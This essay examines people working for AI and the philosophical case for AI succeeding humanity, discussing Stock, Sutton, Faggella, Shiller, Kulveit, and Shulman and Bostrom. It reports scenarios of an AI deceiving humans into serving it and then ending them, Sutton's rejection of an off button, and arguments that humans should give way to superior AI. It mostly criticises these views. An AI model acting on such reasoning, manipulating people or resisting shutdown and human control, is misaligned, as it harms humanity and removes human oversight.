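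MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman's AI Energy Comparison to Human Development Draws Flak* (2026) reports criticism from industry leaders and sustainability advocates. Futurism went further, complaining that AI leaders keep sounding as if they have "nothing but contempt for the human race". In *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, a lecture given ten days before Altman spoke, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) listed the "computational metaphor" among the ways in which AI research and sales dehumanise people. Altman's talk of "training" a human is a good example. Still, he was defending AI's energy use, and hospitals calculate what an operation costs without supposing that the patient is worth only what she will later produce. His remark shows how easily the metaphor leads to bad accounting, but it is weak evidence that he thinks people matter only for their answers.

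### Stock's willing servants

In *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, an extract from a book he published in 2026, Stock begins with the fear that a superintelligence would exterminate humanity. He replies that people and machines hardly compete for the same places, since people live in a thin, wet film on the Earth's surface and AI does best in a cold vacuum. In his view, almost the only things on Earth that would interest it are people and the materials they dig up.

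He then imagines a not very bright AI deciding what to do with people. It has them build power stations, manufacture chips and mine rare earths, which is "too messy for robots". To avoid a revolt, it convinces them that all this was their own idea and that the machines are serving *them*. Stock jokes that people are already doing this work. They stay late and neglect their families to build server farms, and they are "pretty cheap too", so no sensible superintelligence would want to get rid of them.

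Much of this is satire, and Stock is not recommending servitude. Live Science, which published the extract, notes that he does not believe in doomsday scenarios. But his reassurance seems sincere, and part of it depends on people staying useful.

The AI in the story treats people merely as means by any of the tests philosophers have proposed. Its servants cannot consent to a plan that works only if they don't know about it, and it would do whatever suited it best. Real people who build server farms are not being treated this way. An engineer who works late on a model has her own reasons, good or bad, and nobody has to trick her into it. If a superintelligence later finds the server farm convenient, it will have benefited from her work without having used her, just as a burglar can benefit from a large window without having used the builder who put it in.

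### How far usefulness protects

There is some historical evidence that states take better care of people when they need them. Harari (2017), in *Homo Deus*, a talk at the Carnegie Council, pointed out that even Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union built hospitals and schools for ordinary people, because Hitler and Stalin needed millions of healthy soldiers and workers. Harari fears that this incentive is disappearing. The best armies already rely on small professional forces and drones, and if the economy changes in the same way, most people will join a "useless class" without economic or military value "and, therefore, also no political power".

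The history of Nazi Germany also shows that being useful gave people only limited protection. The regime murdered disabled people and psychiatric patients, and the forms it used to select them asked what work each patient could do. It worked concentration camp prisoners to death even when it wanted their labour, because it could easily replace them with new prisoners.

Suppose a worker produces $30 of value an hour and costs $20 an hour to keep, while a robot that does the same work costs $25. An owner who cares only about profit will keep the worker. If the robot's cost falls to $15, he will replace her, unless getting rid of her costs more than he would save. She is as skilled and reliable as before, but her security depended on the price of a robot. If she has moral status, her claim not to be killed or left to starve stays the same whatever robots cost.

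Stock describes how an AI could eliminate humanity by waiting a hundred years. In that time people would put it in charge of their vehicles, commerce and power supply, and would train robots to do everything that humans now do. One day it would turn itself off, and the world would go dark. By serving the AI, people would have made themselves less useful to it, because they had trained their replacements, and easier to discard, because they could no longer live without it.

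To reach that ending, Stock has to assume that the AI feels no gratitude, has no curiosity about its makers and begrudges them even the little energy they need. He thinks these assumptions are far-fetched. If he is right, people would be fairly safe, but much of their safety would come from the AI's character rather than their usefulness.

Harari also infers too quickly that "useless" people will have no political power. Pensioners produce little that an army or a factory needs, yet they vote, and governments take care not to upset them. Harari was not very worried about Sweden, where he expected the government to tax companies and support people who had lost their jobs. He was worried about textile workers in Bangladesh, because he did not believe the American government would tax Google to pay them an income. The unemployed Swedes might be just as useless to the economy as those workers,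 but their own government would have an obligation to support them.

### Agents that hire people

The nearest thing to Stock's arrangement is RentAHuman, a website that opened in February 2026. On it, AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, hire people for jobs that need a body. Semafor's *AI agents turn to humans for manual labor tasks* lists advertisements for counting pigeons in Washington at $30 an hour and playing exhibition badminton at $100 an hour. When beer ran low at a convention, an agent helping to run the event paid somebody to bring more. Becher (2026), *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'*, calls the people who do these jobs "meatworkers".

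RentAHuman has far more willing workers than jobs. Santa Cruz Works' *Rent-a-Human* cites WIRED's count of more than 518,000 sign-ups by mid-February, against roughly 11,000 advertisements, or about 47 people for each. Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026) reports that its writer "didn't make a single cent". On the website of its backer, the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, the company predicts that AI will increase demand for human work. Total demand may grow, but someone competing with 46 others to count pigeons has little bargaining power. The company also has people collect data for robotics firms, whose robots may eventually do such jobs.

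The pigeon counter can read the advertisement, see the pay and ignore it, which gives her more say than many employees have. Parfit's test depends on the attitudes of whoever is using her. Nobody knows whether today's agents have such attitudes, but the people who deploy them do, so theirs are the ones to examine. The strongest reason to think she is treated as a mere means is that she may not know who wants the pigeons counted or why. An agent could divide a harmful project into errands that each look harmless. Semafor hopes that no advertisement asks anyone to "synthesize viral DNA". Someone who unknowingly delivered a parcel for such a project would have agreed to deliver the parcel, but not to help with the project.

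### The reverse centaur

A person can also end up serving a machine that did not hire him. In *Reverse centaurs are the answer to the AI paradox* (2025), Cory Doctorow, a science fiction writer and critic of the technology industry, borrows two terms from the study of automation. A centaur is a person assisted by a machine, and a reverse centaur is a person who assists a machine. Doctorow gives the example of a freelance writer whose name appeared on a summer reading list full of books that did not exist. The writer had produced almost all of a 64-page newspaper supplement, a job for dozens of writers, editors and fact-checkers. He could have done it only with a chatbot, and he had no time to check what it wrote. Doctorow concludes that the writer's real job was to take the blame for the chatbot's mistakes.

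Doctorow compares this with his own use of AI, in which he was free to decide when the tool was useful. He wanted to quote a remark but could not remember where he had heard it, so he used a model on his laptop to transcribe 30 hours of podcasts, found the remark and checked it against the recording.

The writer's case is unusual because the publisher used him for being a person. A chatbot cannot be held responsible, so the publisher needed someone readers could blame, but it gave him a workload that prevented him from acting responsibly.

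It is less clear whether he consented. Doctorow's 2026 book, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, defines a reverse centaur as someone "conscripted" into assisting a machine. But he was a freelancer who took a commission, and Doctorow admits that nobody knows whether his boss told him to use AI. If he could have refused the job or asked for more time without losing his income, he was careless but had not been conscripted.

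### A rating job at $16 an hour

People also work for AI by labelling data and grading the answers of models in training, which Bender's lecture calls "ghost work". In September 2025 the journalist Varsha Bansal reported in *The Guardian* that GlobalLogic, a contractor, employed thousands of people in the United States to rate the output of Google's AI products. Pay started at $16 an hour for generalists and $21 for specialists. One generalist, a technical writer from Texas, had answered a recruiter's message about work as a "writing analyst". Instead she rated and moderated what the AI wrote, and after a while she was given only violent and sexual material. She said that neither the job title nor the description had mentioned moderation, and that nobody had asked her to sign a consent form. She also said that the pressure to finish each task within ten minutes had given her panic attacks,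 and that her employer had offered no support for them.

If her account is accurate, she did not consent to this work when she took the job, because she had agreed to a different one. Whether she consented later is harder to judge, since she was still doing the work more than a year after she started, when she knew exactly what it involved. Her staying is good evidence of consent if she could have found similar pay elsewhere, but poor evidence if quitting would have meant losing her home.

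The attitude test depends on what the employer would have given up for the rater's sake. A warning in the advertisement would have cost almost nothing, and counselling or a few more minutes per task would have cost a little. An employer who won't spend even that much seems to regard the rater as equipment. But there may be a more innocent explanation; for example, the recruiter may not have known what the work would become. GlobalLogic's internal discussions would help to settle that. WIRED reported the same month that the company had laid off more than 200 raters during a dispute over pay and conditions. Documents WIRED saw suggested that the company was using the raters' work to train a system to replace them, so the raters, like Stock's servants, may have been helping to make themselves unnecessary.

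Low pay is a separate complaint, because an employer can exploit people who have genuinely consented and deceive people whom he pays well. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse and violence to help OpenAI train a filter. When their employer ended the contract early, some of them objected because they needed the money. They may have been underpaid and badly harmed, but they did want to keep the job.

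### Is working for a machine different?

A defender of work that serves advanced AI can reply that working for the benefit of something nonhuman isn't degrading. Grooms look after racehorses and gardeners look after orchids, and few people think this reduces them to mere means. If the machine has no interests, the work benefits its owners and users, as work in a car factory does. If it does have interests, looking after it resembles nursing or keeping a stable. Either way, paid or voluntary work for a machine would be no worse than other paid or voluntary work.

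This reply is correct about the pigeon counter, as far as anyone knows, and about well-informed raters with other ways to earn a living. The rater from Texas complained about what a company had failed to tell her, and she would have had the same complaint if she had been moderating posts written by people. To judge any of these jobs, we would need to know what the worker was told, what would have happened if she had refused, and whether the employer would have accepted some loss to protect her. It would also help to know what the employer planned for the workers once the machine could work without them.

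The reply is less convincing for the future Stock describes. It relies on the worker being able to leave, and people can leave a bad employer because other employers exist or the state will support them until they find one. If one superintelligence controlled the power, the food and all the jobs, people who refused to serve it would have nowhere to go. We could then learn very little from their agreement, even if the work was pleasant and the AI never lied to them.

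## What arguments are given for letting AI succeed humanity?

The superintelligence in Stock's story keeps people because they are useful to it. Successionists think a good enough AI should inherit the world whether or not it has any use for us. Some expect humanity to die out, others expect it only to lose control, and most hope the transition will be peaceful.

### Sutton on the next step

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in his field, for his work on reinforcement learning, in which programs learn by trial and error. In an interview with Patel in September 2025, he gave four reasons why he thinks succession to AI, or to humans augmented by it, is inevitable. He argued that no government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, so nobody can decide against it; that researchers will eventually discover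 how intelligence works; that they will not stop at the human level; and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time.

Sutton's reasons for predicting succession show at most that it is likely. Without a world government, countries still agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, although this was easier because industry had substitutes. The most powerful people today are seldom the cleverest, since votes, inheritance and armies also confer power. Sutton's prediction is more convincing if AIs end up as far ahead of us in intelligence as we are of chimpanzees.

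Sutton told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and he gave reasons for welcoming it besides its inevitability. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he said that building one would show they had succeeded. He also asked Patel to take the point of view of the universe, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things replicate, so parents can make an intelligent child without knowing how intelligence works. The makers of designed minds would understand them and could change them, and those minds could go on to design others. Sutton counts the arrival of designed minds among the "four great stages of the universe". In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton (2026) recommends embracing it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

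His description does not fit today's AI very well. Developers train large models on data instead of specifying their behavior, and they often can't explain why a model behaved as it did. Even if he is right about the stages, cosmic evolution has no more authority over what we ought to do than the effective accelerationists' thermodynamic tendency. Larry Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step", but being natural would not make it desirable. Landymore, in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, adds that successionists call humanity an expendable stepping stone while assuming that stepping stones have an important role in the cosmos.

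A successionist can also argue, without appealing to cosmic history, that the new minds would have better lives or make a better world.

### AIs as children and descendants

Sutton often compares AIs to children. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes at length from a *Wall Street Journal* essay by David A. Price. Sutton asked Price whether a parent would want a button to turn off a child who did the wrong thing. Price asked in turn whether Sutton would be at peace with AIs that decided to wipe out humanity. Sutton said there was nothing "sacred about human DNA". If people really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

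That comes close to permitting people to be sacrificed, though only under a condition that Sutton did not say was met. It is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel, that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", because people wiped out by someone else's decision have not volunteered.

The economist Robin Hanson developed the comparison with descendants further in "Most AI Fear Is Future Fear" (2023), where he argued that people who fear AI are mostly afraid of change. Given enough time, our biological descendants would also become far more capable than we are and hold values we would find strange, yet we do not usually think this entitles us to stop them. AIs will also inherit much from us, because people build them and train them on human writing. Hanson therefore thinks we should give them some of the tolerance we have for our great-great-grandchildren.

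Patel raised an objection with Sutton that applies equally to Hanson. The Nazis were human, he said, and we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we learned they would be Nazis. Being related to our successors would not be enough to reassure us. He suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, giving them sound values such as honesty without planning their careers.

Sutton replied that most people have never had much influence over the world anyway, for example over who controls the atom bombs. He thought the present state of humanity "pretty bad" and warned against feeling entitled to the future because we were here first. He also doubted that there are universal values to teach. But NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his belief that superintelligent agents would be an "unalloyed good" for the world, and it is difficult to see how he could know that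 if nobody can agree on what good values are.

The comparison between AI and children supports less than successionists want. Parents have no off-button for a child because she has moral status and because there are other ways to stop her if she becomes dangerous. The police can arrest a grown daughter who tries to kill her parents without wrongly denying her independence. Parents also don't have to die or give up their house once their children can run it better.

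### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research firm, has done more than anyone to organise the successionists. On his podcast, *The Trajectory*, he asks what should come "after man", and he uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so far beyond us that we would want it to take our place. In September 2025 he held an invitation-only symposium on the subject at the New York Academy of Sciences. According to Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the guests included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that shape American AI policy. The organisers admitted the reporter on condition that she name only the keynote speakers.

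In his talk, Faggella called consciousness a flame, perhaps the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and humanity the torch that carries it for now. He asked whether we shouldn't let AI carry the flame if it could take it much further and experience bliss we cannot imagine. The audience applauded loudly. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience he wanted AI to remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella praised Carson's courage and said this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree with him.

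Over drinks afterwards, the guests disagreed about what should happen. A biologist said that AI should work out how to merge with humans and then direct its own evolution, though only a select group of people would survive. A researcher from a large AI company thought it would be fine if no humans survived. He said the human spirit would live on in AIs because they have learned from human writing.

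The biologist's plan leaves out most of the people alive, and he doesn't seem to have said what would happen to them. The researcher's consolation would also apply to libraries, which contain much human writing, but few people would accept extinction just because the libraries would survive.

Vox concludes that successionism is becoming "highly influential". One symposium is weak evidence for this, because people can attend without agreeing, as Carson showed. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, who has heard such views at dinners and parties for AI researchers, told Price that believers are few but hold very influential positions.

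### Shiller's argument for replacement

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), gives the most careful argument for succession. He assumes that we will be able to create artificial minds that resemble ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness. He also assumes that it will be fairly easy to make them without our cruelty, bias and ageing.

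Shiller's moral argument begins with a principle most people accept, that it is wrong to make ourselves a little richer in ways that leave future generations much worse off, even if our choice affects who those people are. For example, a country that builds motorways instead of railways changes who meets whom, so different people will live there in a hundred years. If the motorways ruin the climate, railways would not have been better for these people, because they would never have been born. Shiller reasons that if building the motorways was still wrong, it was wrong because it led to less well-being, whoever has it. But then we have the same sort of reason to bring about more well-being. His conclusion, which he calls the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we should greatly improve the lives of future generations whenever this requires comparatively little sacrifice from us.

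If artificial beings could live much better lives using the farmland, energy and space that humans need, the principle implies that we should have artificial children instead of natural ones. Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once this becomes possible, we should "engineer the extinction of the human race" and devote our resources to our successors.

Shiller calls replacing ourselves "the good and decent thing" for us to do as a species, but he rules out force and suicide. He imagines each human generation being smaller than the one before, with the last people enjoying the company of their artificial offspring. He doesn't claim that anyone has a duty to take part, or that the state should prevent anyone from having natural children.

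To the objection that imperfections make our lives deeper, Shiller answers that we could design artificial beings with whatever imperfections are good for them, and that it would be a remarkable coincidence if evolution had given us exactly the right amount of misery. Others would prefer to improve human beings, but he thinks that repairing a body nobody designed will be harder than starting afresh, and that even perfect humans would need to eat. If what matters is humanity's contribution to diversity, he thinks artificial beings could be far more varied, and we could keep "a token number" of humans in small communities.

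Shiller adds that readers may treat the whole argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. Much of it does not depend on the details of his version, and Faggella and Sutton rely on something similar when they talk about the good that AI could bring. In general terms, it runs as follows:

1. The value of a life depends on capacities such as consciousness, feeling and understanding, and not on the material that produces them.
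2. AIs could have these capacities to a higher degree than humans.
3. We ought to bring about as much value as we can.
4. Human survival, or human control, would leave less room for the more valuable AIs.
5. So we should give way.

### Does the material matter?

A patient's life would be worth no less if Moravec's robot surgeon replaced only a few of her neurons and left her thoughts and feelings unchanged. Shiller thinks it matters just as little that our successors might be made of silicon and "do not emerge directly from our genitals". Faggella told Price that "opposable thumbs" will not remain the sole locus of moral value until the end of the universe.

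The Vox reporter objects that value must always be value *to* someone, and that we are valuable to ourselves. This is a good answer to anyone who claims to speak for the universe, which has no preferences about who inhabits it. It doesn't answer Shiller, because the lives of his artificial beings would also be valuable to those beings.

It is therefore reasonable to accept that what a being is made of does not matter in itself. But it follows only that a conscious AI's interests would count, and it would be strange to conclude that because another being's life matters, it is acceptable for ours to end. Some successionists go further and call any preference for humans speciesism, but that charge would need its own argument.

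### Would the successors be conscious?

Faggella's argument fails if the AI that succeeds us has no experiences. Experience may depend on features of living brains that a computer does not reproduce, in which case an AI could write a moving account of grief without feeling anything. Shiller admits that this is open to debate. He argues that artificial neurons, put together in the right structures, would produce creatures that act exactly as we do, and that we would then be under "considerable pressure" to think they have experiences like ours.

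That pressure is weaker for AIs built in other ways. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, discuss a test for machine consciousness proposed by the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner, which examines how a machine handles ideas such as reincarnation and leaving one's body. Lavazza and Vilaça think advanced language models could easily pass it unless their training held them back. A model trained on thousands of human accounts of these ideas can discuss them fluently whether or not it is conscious, so its answers are very weak evidence either way.

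Successionists may reply that a small chance of a wonderful future is worth the risk. Suppose a human future has a value of 1, and a future of AIs has a value of 100 if they are conscious and 0 if they are not. If there is a 2% chance that they are conscious, replacing humanity has an expected value of 2, so someone who cared only about expected value would choose it. Most people would think this insane, because there is a 98% chance that nobody would be left to experience anything.

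But even someone who accepts such gambles should wait. If a century of research could settle the question, and the future might last a million years, waiting would give up only about 0.01% of what was at stake and could prevent the loss of everything. The astronomer Martin Rees took a conditional view of this kind in an interview with Faggella, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. Shiller's thesis is also compatible with waiting, because it applies only once suitable creatures are possible. He rightly warns that people who rely entirely on doubts about consciousness will have no argument left if those doubts are resolved.

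### Do we owe the world the most value?

Shiller's principle applies only when the sacrifice required of us is comparatively small, so he has to show that human extinction would meet that condition. He doesn't assume that we must always do whatever produces the most value, which few people believe.

Succession by AI might be comfortable for the last generations of humans, but people also care about what happens after their deaths. They plant trees, endow schools, and want their languages and families to continue. Danaher gives successionists some support in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, where he argues that our lives would have more meaning if humanlike lives continued after we died, and that artificial offspring could provide this. Someone who had spent her life on mathematics might be glad to know that artificial mathematicians would carry on her work, but someone who wanted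 grandchildren probably wouldn't consider artificial offspring a substitute. Danaher's argument also supports only creating artificial offspring, which we could do while still having human children.

The choice would also affect billions of people who have not agreed to it. Jan Kulveit, in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, points out that most people want their children to inherit the future, so the main ways to bring about succession are "force or trickery". Sutton could repeat that ordinary people have never controlled the important decisions, but if they have had too little say, that is hardly a reason to give them none in a decision this large.

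Shiller argues that people could die out by choice. At one child per couple, each generation would be half as large as the one before, and a population of eight billion would fall to a single person in about 33 generations, or roughly a thousand years. Every community on Earth would have to keep having small families for that whole time. A single religious group whose members preferred to have six children each would be enough to prevent extinction. Shiller can therefore expect extinction without force only if everyone comes to agree with him. Otherwise, some families could decline his advice, and the world would contain both humans and AIs.

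### Is there room for both?

Shiller's case for human extinction depends on scarcity, mainly on Earth, where land used to grow wheat for humans can't be used for anything else. Successionists who talk about spreading consciousness through the universe have a much weaker case. The Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light, so AIs that could collect the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving the planet to us.

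Under Shiller's own principle, we should make sacrifices only when they are comparatively small and bring great improvements. Removing the last humans would be a very large sacrifice for them and bring only a tiny improvement, though a strict maximiser would want that half-billionth too. Shiller's willingness to keep a token number of people also shows that he doesn't regard their share as intolerable.

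Several writers have described how people and AIs might live alongside each other. In 2026 Forethought, a research organisation, published a case for handing the future to AIs that pursue what is really good. It suggests a deal in which current human values would govern the space around us, while AIs used distant regions to produce as much value as possible. In a conversation with Faggella, *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the “Successor”*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith proposed that our successor be our own civilisation, grown wiser with the help of AI. Sutton himself sometimes speaks in favour of coexistence. BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear* reports that he advocated "decentralized cooperation", in which people or machines pursue different goals to their mutual benefit.

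Sutton objects to controlling AIs, which is different from living alongside them. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as mere slaves. If they are conscious and have aims of their own, he may well be right. But freeing them would not oblige people to give up their lives or let AIs govern them.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By this definition, people could lose control of the things they care about, such as their food supply and friendships, without any AI gaining it, for example if AI disrupted the systems they rely on. They could also keep control of those things without directing what AIs do, so a successionist can oppose the ownership of AIs and still let people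 run their own lives.

The strongest reply is that an arrangement in which people keep the Earth would not last. If Sutton is right that the most intelligent beings eventually gain the resources and power, people would keep it only as long as the AIs let them. This is a serious worry about coexistence and a reason to be careful about which AIs we build. But it doesn't show that people ought to give way, just as a small country next to an empire has no duty to surrender its independence even if it expects to lose it one day.

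### An heir only if extinction threatens

Lavazza and Vilaça instead want a successor that would carry on as much of our value as possible if something such as climate change or an incurable virus one day made our extinction unavoidable. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" and that we should still try to prevent our extinction.

Lavazza and Vilaça draw on Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans to have a robot take the place of her dying daughter. Humanoid robots would observe particular people, copy their voices, knowledge, tastes and affections, and add recorded memories. There would probably be too few robots to copy everyone. Since people would disagree about whom to copy and which traits to keep, they suggest leaving the choice to an algorithm. They don't expect the robots to be conscious in the way we are, but they think robots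 that behaved morally would have a kind of value between the instrumental and the intrinsic. The robots might also restart life from chemicals and guide its evolution toward conscious beings like us.

Alexandre Erler, in *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), replies that the effort would be better spent on preventing extinction. He also objects to the suggestion that a network of successors might stop a rogue superintelligence from interfering with the plan, because friendly AIs powerful enough to do that should be able to stop it from killing us. He grants that it would be irresponsible to have no plan for the worst case, so he considers what the plan would save.

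Erler thinks unconscious robots would save rather little. He asks how many of us would want extra years of life as a sort of sleepwalker, acquiring encyclopaedic knowledge or writing a great novel without being aware of it. He also imagines a world of programs like AlphaZero, which taught itself to play chess and Go better than any human, each advancing its field with no conscious observer. Neither seems worth much. Erler concludes that Lavazza and Vilaça have really given us a reason to find out how to create *conscious* AI, and how to tell whether we have done so.

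His criticism is convincing, except that unconscious robots could still be valuable if they brought conscious life back. Anyone who cares about humanity could support the plan for that reason, even if they reject succession. *Why I Am Not a Successionist* rejects being "better" than us as a reason to choose an AI successor, but accepts that a worthy one would be worth building if our extinction were almost inevitable. Similarly, a parent can name a guardian for her children in case she dies without wanting the guardian to take over while she is alive.

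### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit, who studies AI risk, attributes the appeal of successionism to the strain of working on AI. Many people in the industry know the arguments that AI could end in catastrophe but are speeding up its development anyway. They want to see themselves as heroes, and they may be sad about a future in which human achievements no longer matter. Any idea that relieves this tension has an advantage over its rivals. Successionism lets AI developers believe that they are heroes on the right side of history and that the future will be good. It is also easy to put together from familiar ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the widening of moral concern to include other races and species, and faith in progress.

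Kulveit supports this with quotations from Faggella, Sutton and others, but he gives no measurements. His account implies that the idea should be most common among people close to advanced AI. What Lanier has heard at dinner parties fits that, but Butler, who was a sheep farmer, fits it less well.

Even a complete explanation of why people believe something would not settle whether it is true. A patient may believe her tumour is benign because she desperately wants it to be, and still be right. Kulveit believes that successionism is false and dangerous, but he sets aside the question of its truth and puts his counterarguments in an appendix. His explanation can still weaken one kind of evidence for the idea. If AI researchers would find succession attractive whether or not it was good, the fact that some of them favour it tells us little about whether it is good.

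The same method can also be used against his own side. One commenter complained that it is bad form to psychologise opponents before answering them, and that somebody could write much the same essay about the spread of concern for AI safety. Successionists already explain their opponents' views in a similar way. Lanier told Price that some AI researchers think people who favour humans have caught a "mind virus", and Shiller attributes resistance to his thesis partly to our attachment to our own existence.

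Kulveit's appendix is more useful against successionism than his main essay. He says there that successionists often defend the modest claim that some handover to AI might one day be desirable, then move to the much bolder claim that whatever succession is likely if we do nothing would be good. Shiller argues only for the modest claim, about creatures designed to be wise and kind, so his paper gives no reason to welcome the first AI able to take over.

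## Would a superior mind count for more than a human being?

Even a wise and kind successor to humanity might have a stronger claim than people do to the land and energy that people live on. Suppose a clinic has one dose of a painkiller that works on both humans and conscious AIs, and one patient of each kind. If the dose would spare the AI far more pain, the doctor has a reason to give it to the AI, and she would have the same reason if both patients were human. If it would spare both patients the same amount of pain, she has a reason to favour the AI only if its pain matters more than the human's equal pain, which would mean that the AI has a higher moral status.

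*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020 draft; published as a chapter in 2021) names two kinds of beings with these advantages. A superbeneficiary is "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources", and a superpatient is "a being with superhuman moral status". One mind could be both, and the advantages might then multiply. If the dose would spare the AI ten times as much pain, and each unit of its pain counted ten times as much, treating the AI would be a hundred times as important.

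The idea of the superbeneficiary comes from Robert Nozick, who imagined "utility monsters" in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). These monsters get "enormously greater sums of utility from any sacrifice of others" than the others lose. Utilitarians hold that we should maximize total well-being, so they would apparently have to sacrifice everyone to the monster. Nozick offered this as an objection to utilitarianism. Parfit thought it hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human one, though he pointed out that a large enough population would have a similar effect. Shulman and Bostrom think engineers might one day build minds like Nozick's monsters, but they avoid the word "monster" because they find it pejorative.

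### Getting more from the same resources

A human being needs food, warmth and a roof, which may one day cost far more than running a digital mind. Shulman and Bostrom imagine that the energy needed to keep one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which is 120 times as much life. With enough hardware, a digital mind might also fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, because computer chips already run millions of times faster than neurons fire.

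A superior mind's pleasures might also be greater than ours. An animal caught in a fire can lose, within moments, all the offspring it would ever have had, whereas no single meal does it nearly as much good. Evolution has therefore probably made our pains more intense than our pleasures, and made our pleasures fade through boredom and satiety. An engineer would not have to copy this, and could perhaps build a mind whose pleasures were as intense as the worst human suffering.

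If well-being instead consists in getting what one wants, a designer could give a mind wants that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish that at least fourteen stars exist. If well-being includes knowledge, friendship and achievement, a digital mind might have more of each than any human could. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that superbeneficiaries are possible on most popular theories of well-being.

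Cheaper and faster minds would be superbeneficiaries even if each hour of their lives were no better than an hour of ours. The mind that wants fourteen stars is a weaker case, because few people would say that it was thriving, and some philosophers refuse to count the satisfaction of pointless wishes. A designer also couldn't simply make a mind's wishes stronger. As Shulman and Bostrom explain, an agent's choices show only how much it wants one thing compared with another, so multiplying every number on its preference scale by a thousand would not change what it chose.

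*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Shulman and Bostrom confuse individuals with groups. They define a superbeneficiary as an individual, but they also count how fast digital minds could multiply as a reason to expect superbeneficiaries. The objection is right about the definition, but the numbers would matter anyway. If a million digital minds each had a human's status and needs, none of them would count for more than a human, but together they would outweigh a town. Insisting that all persons are equal does not avoid this result, because the million outweigh the town if each person counts equally.

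Non-utilitarians therefore have the same problem. Shulman and Bostrom give the example of a basic income that a government pays everyone after AI has taken their jobs. If digital minds qualified for it and could copy themselves quickly, equal payments would soon shrink below what a human needs to live on. To see what would be fair, they suggest imagining that people could make a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine. We would probably ration births or require parents to put up money for each child, and we could apply the same rules to digital minds without treating them as inferior.

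### Dividing a thousand units

Rationing births would not help against a single mind that got far more well-being from resources than we do. Suppose humans and such an AI share 1,000 units of resources. Humans get one point of well-being from each unit, and the AI gets 1,000. If the AI takes everything, the total is 1,000,000 points, and if humans take everything, it is 1,000. If humans get 1 percent, or 10 units, they have 10 points and the AI has 990,000. The total is then 9,990 points, or just under 1 percent, lower than if the AI took everything.

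Shulman and Bostrom propose a similar compromise with a smaller human share. They compare giving everything to humans, giving everything to superbeneficiaries, and giving superbeneficiaries 99.99 percent and humans 0.01 percent. Someone who cares only about total well-being should find the split about 99.99 percent as good as giving superbeneficiaries everything. They think an ordinary human might find it more than 90 percent as good as humans having everything.

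That last figure depends on economic growth and diminishing returns, which the example leaves out. In the example, the stock of resources is fixed and the thousandth unit does people as much good as the first, so people who get 1 percent of the units also get only 1 percent of the well-being they could have had. But Shulman and Bostrom expect digital minds to create astronomical wealth. If the world became a million times richer, 0.01 percent of it would be a hundred times what humanity has today, and most people would get little benefit from having more.

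A strict maximiser, who thinks we must always bring about the greatest total, still rejects the compromise because even a nearly best outcome falls short. The missing 1 percent is also large. The 9,990 points lost in the example are almost ten times what humans could have got from all 1,000 units. Shrinking the human share to 0.01 percent reduces the loss, but the AI still gives up 1,000 points for every point that people gain. According to Shulman and Bostrom, simple utilitarianism implies that if superbeneficiaries already exist, we should hand over everything and "let humanity perish if we are no longer instrumentally useful".

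The maximiser might accept the deal for practical reasons. If giving people nothing carried more than a 1 percent risk of a war that destroyed everything, she should give them their 1 percent to avoid that risk. She might also doubt her own theory, and Shulman and Bostrom recommend the compromise partly as a hedge against moral error. But the risk of war protects people only while they can fight. Shulman and Bostrom admit that describing a future in which both sides do well is easier than stopping one from trampling the other later. They suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to preserve the agreement. People would then depend on the character of those minds, as they do in Stock's story of the superintelligence and its servants.

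Many moral theories, however, forbid taking one person's property because somebody else would enjoy it more. Under these theories, a superbeneficiary's greater need does not entitle it to someone else's farm. But this assumes that people have rights a greater mind would have to respect, and some philosophers of moral status question that.

### Are all persons equals?

Philosophers were debating this question before the recent advances in AI, mostly in relation to humans whose abilities might be raised far beyond the normal range by drugs, gene editing or implants. Allen Buchanan gave the standard defence of equality in *Moral status and Human Enhancement* (2009). He treats personhood as the threshold for full moral status. A being crosses it if it can reason about what to do, or take part in mutual accountability, in which people ask one another for reasons and answer for their actions. Agar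 (2012), in *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, a reply to Buchanan, accepts that scientists would raise a sheep's status if they gave it a human mind. Buchanan holds that making a person cleverer would produce only "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being with a higher moral status".

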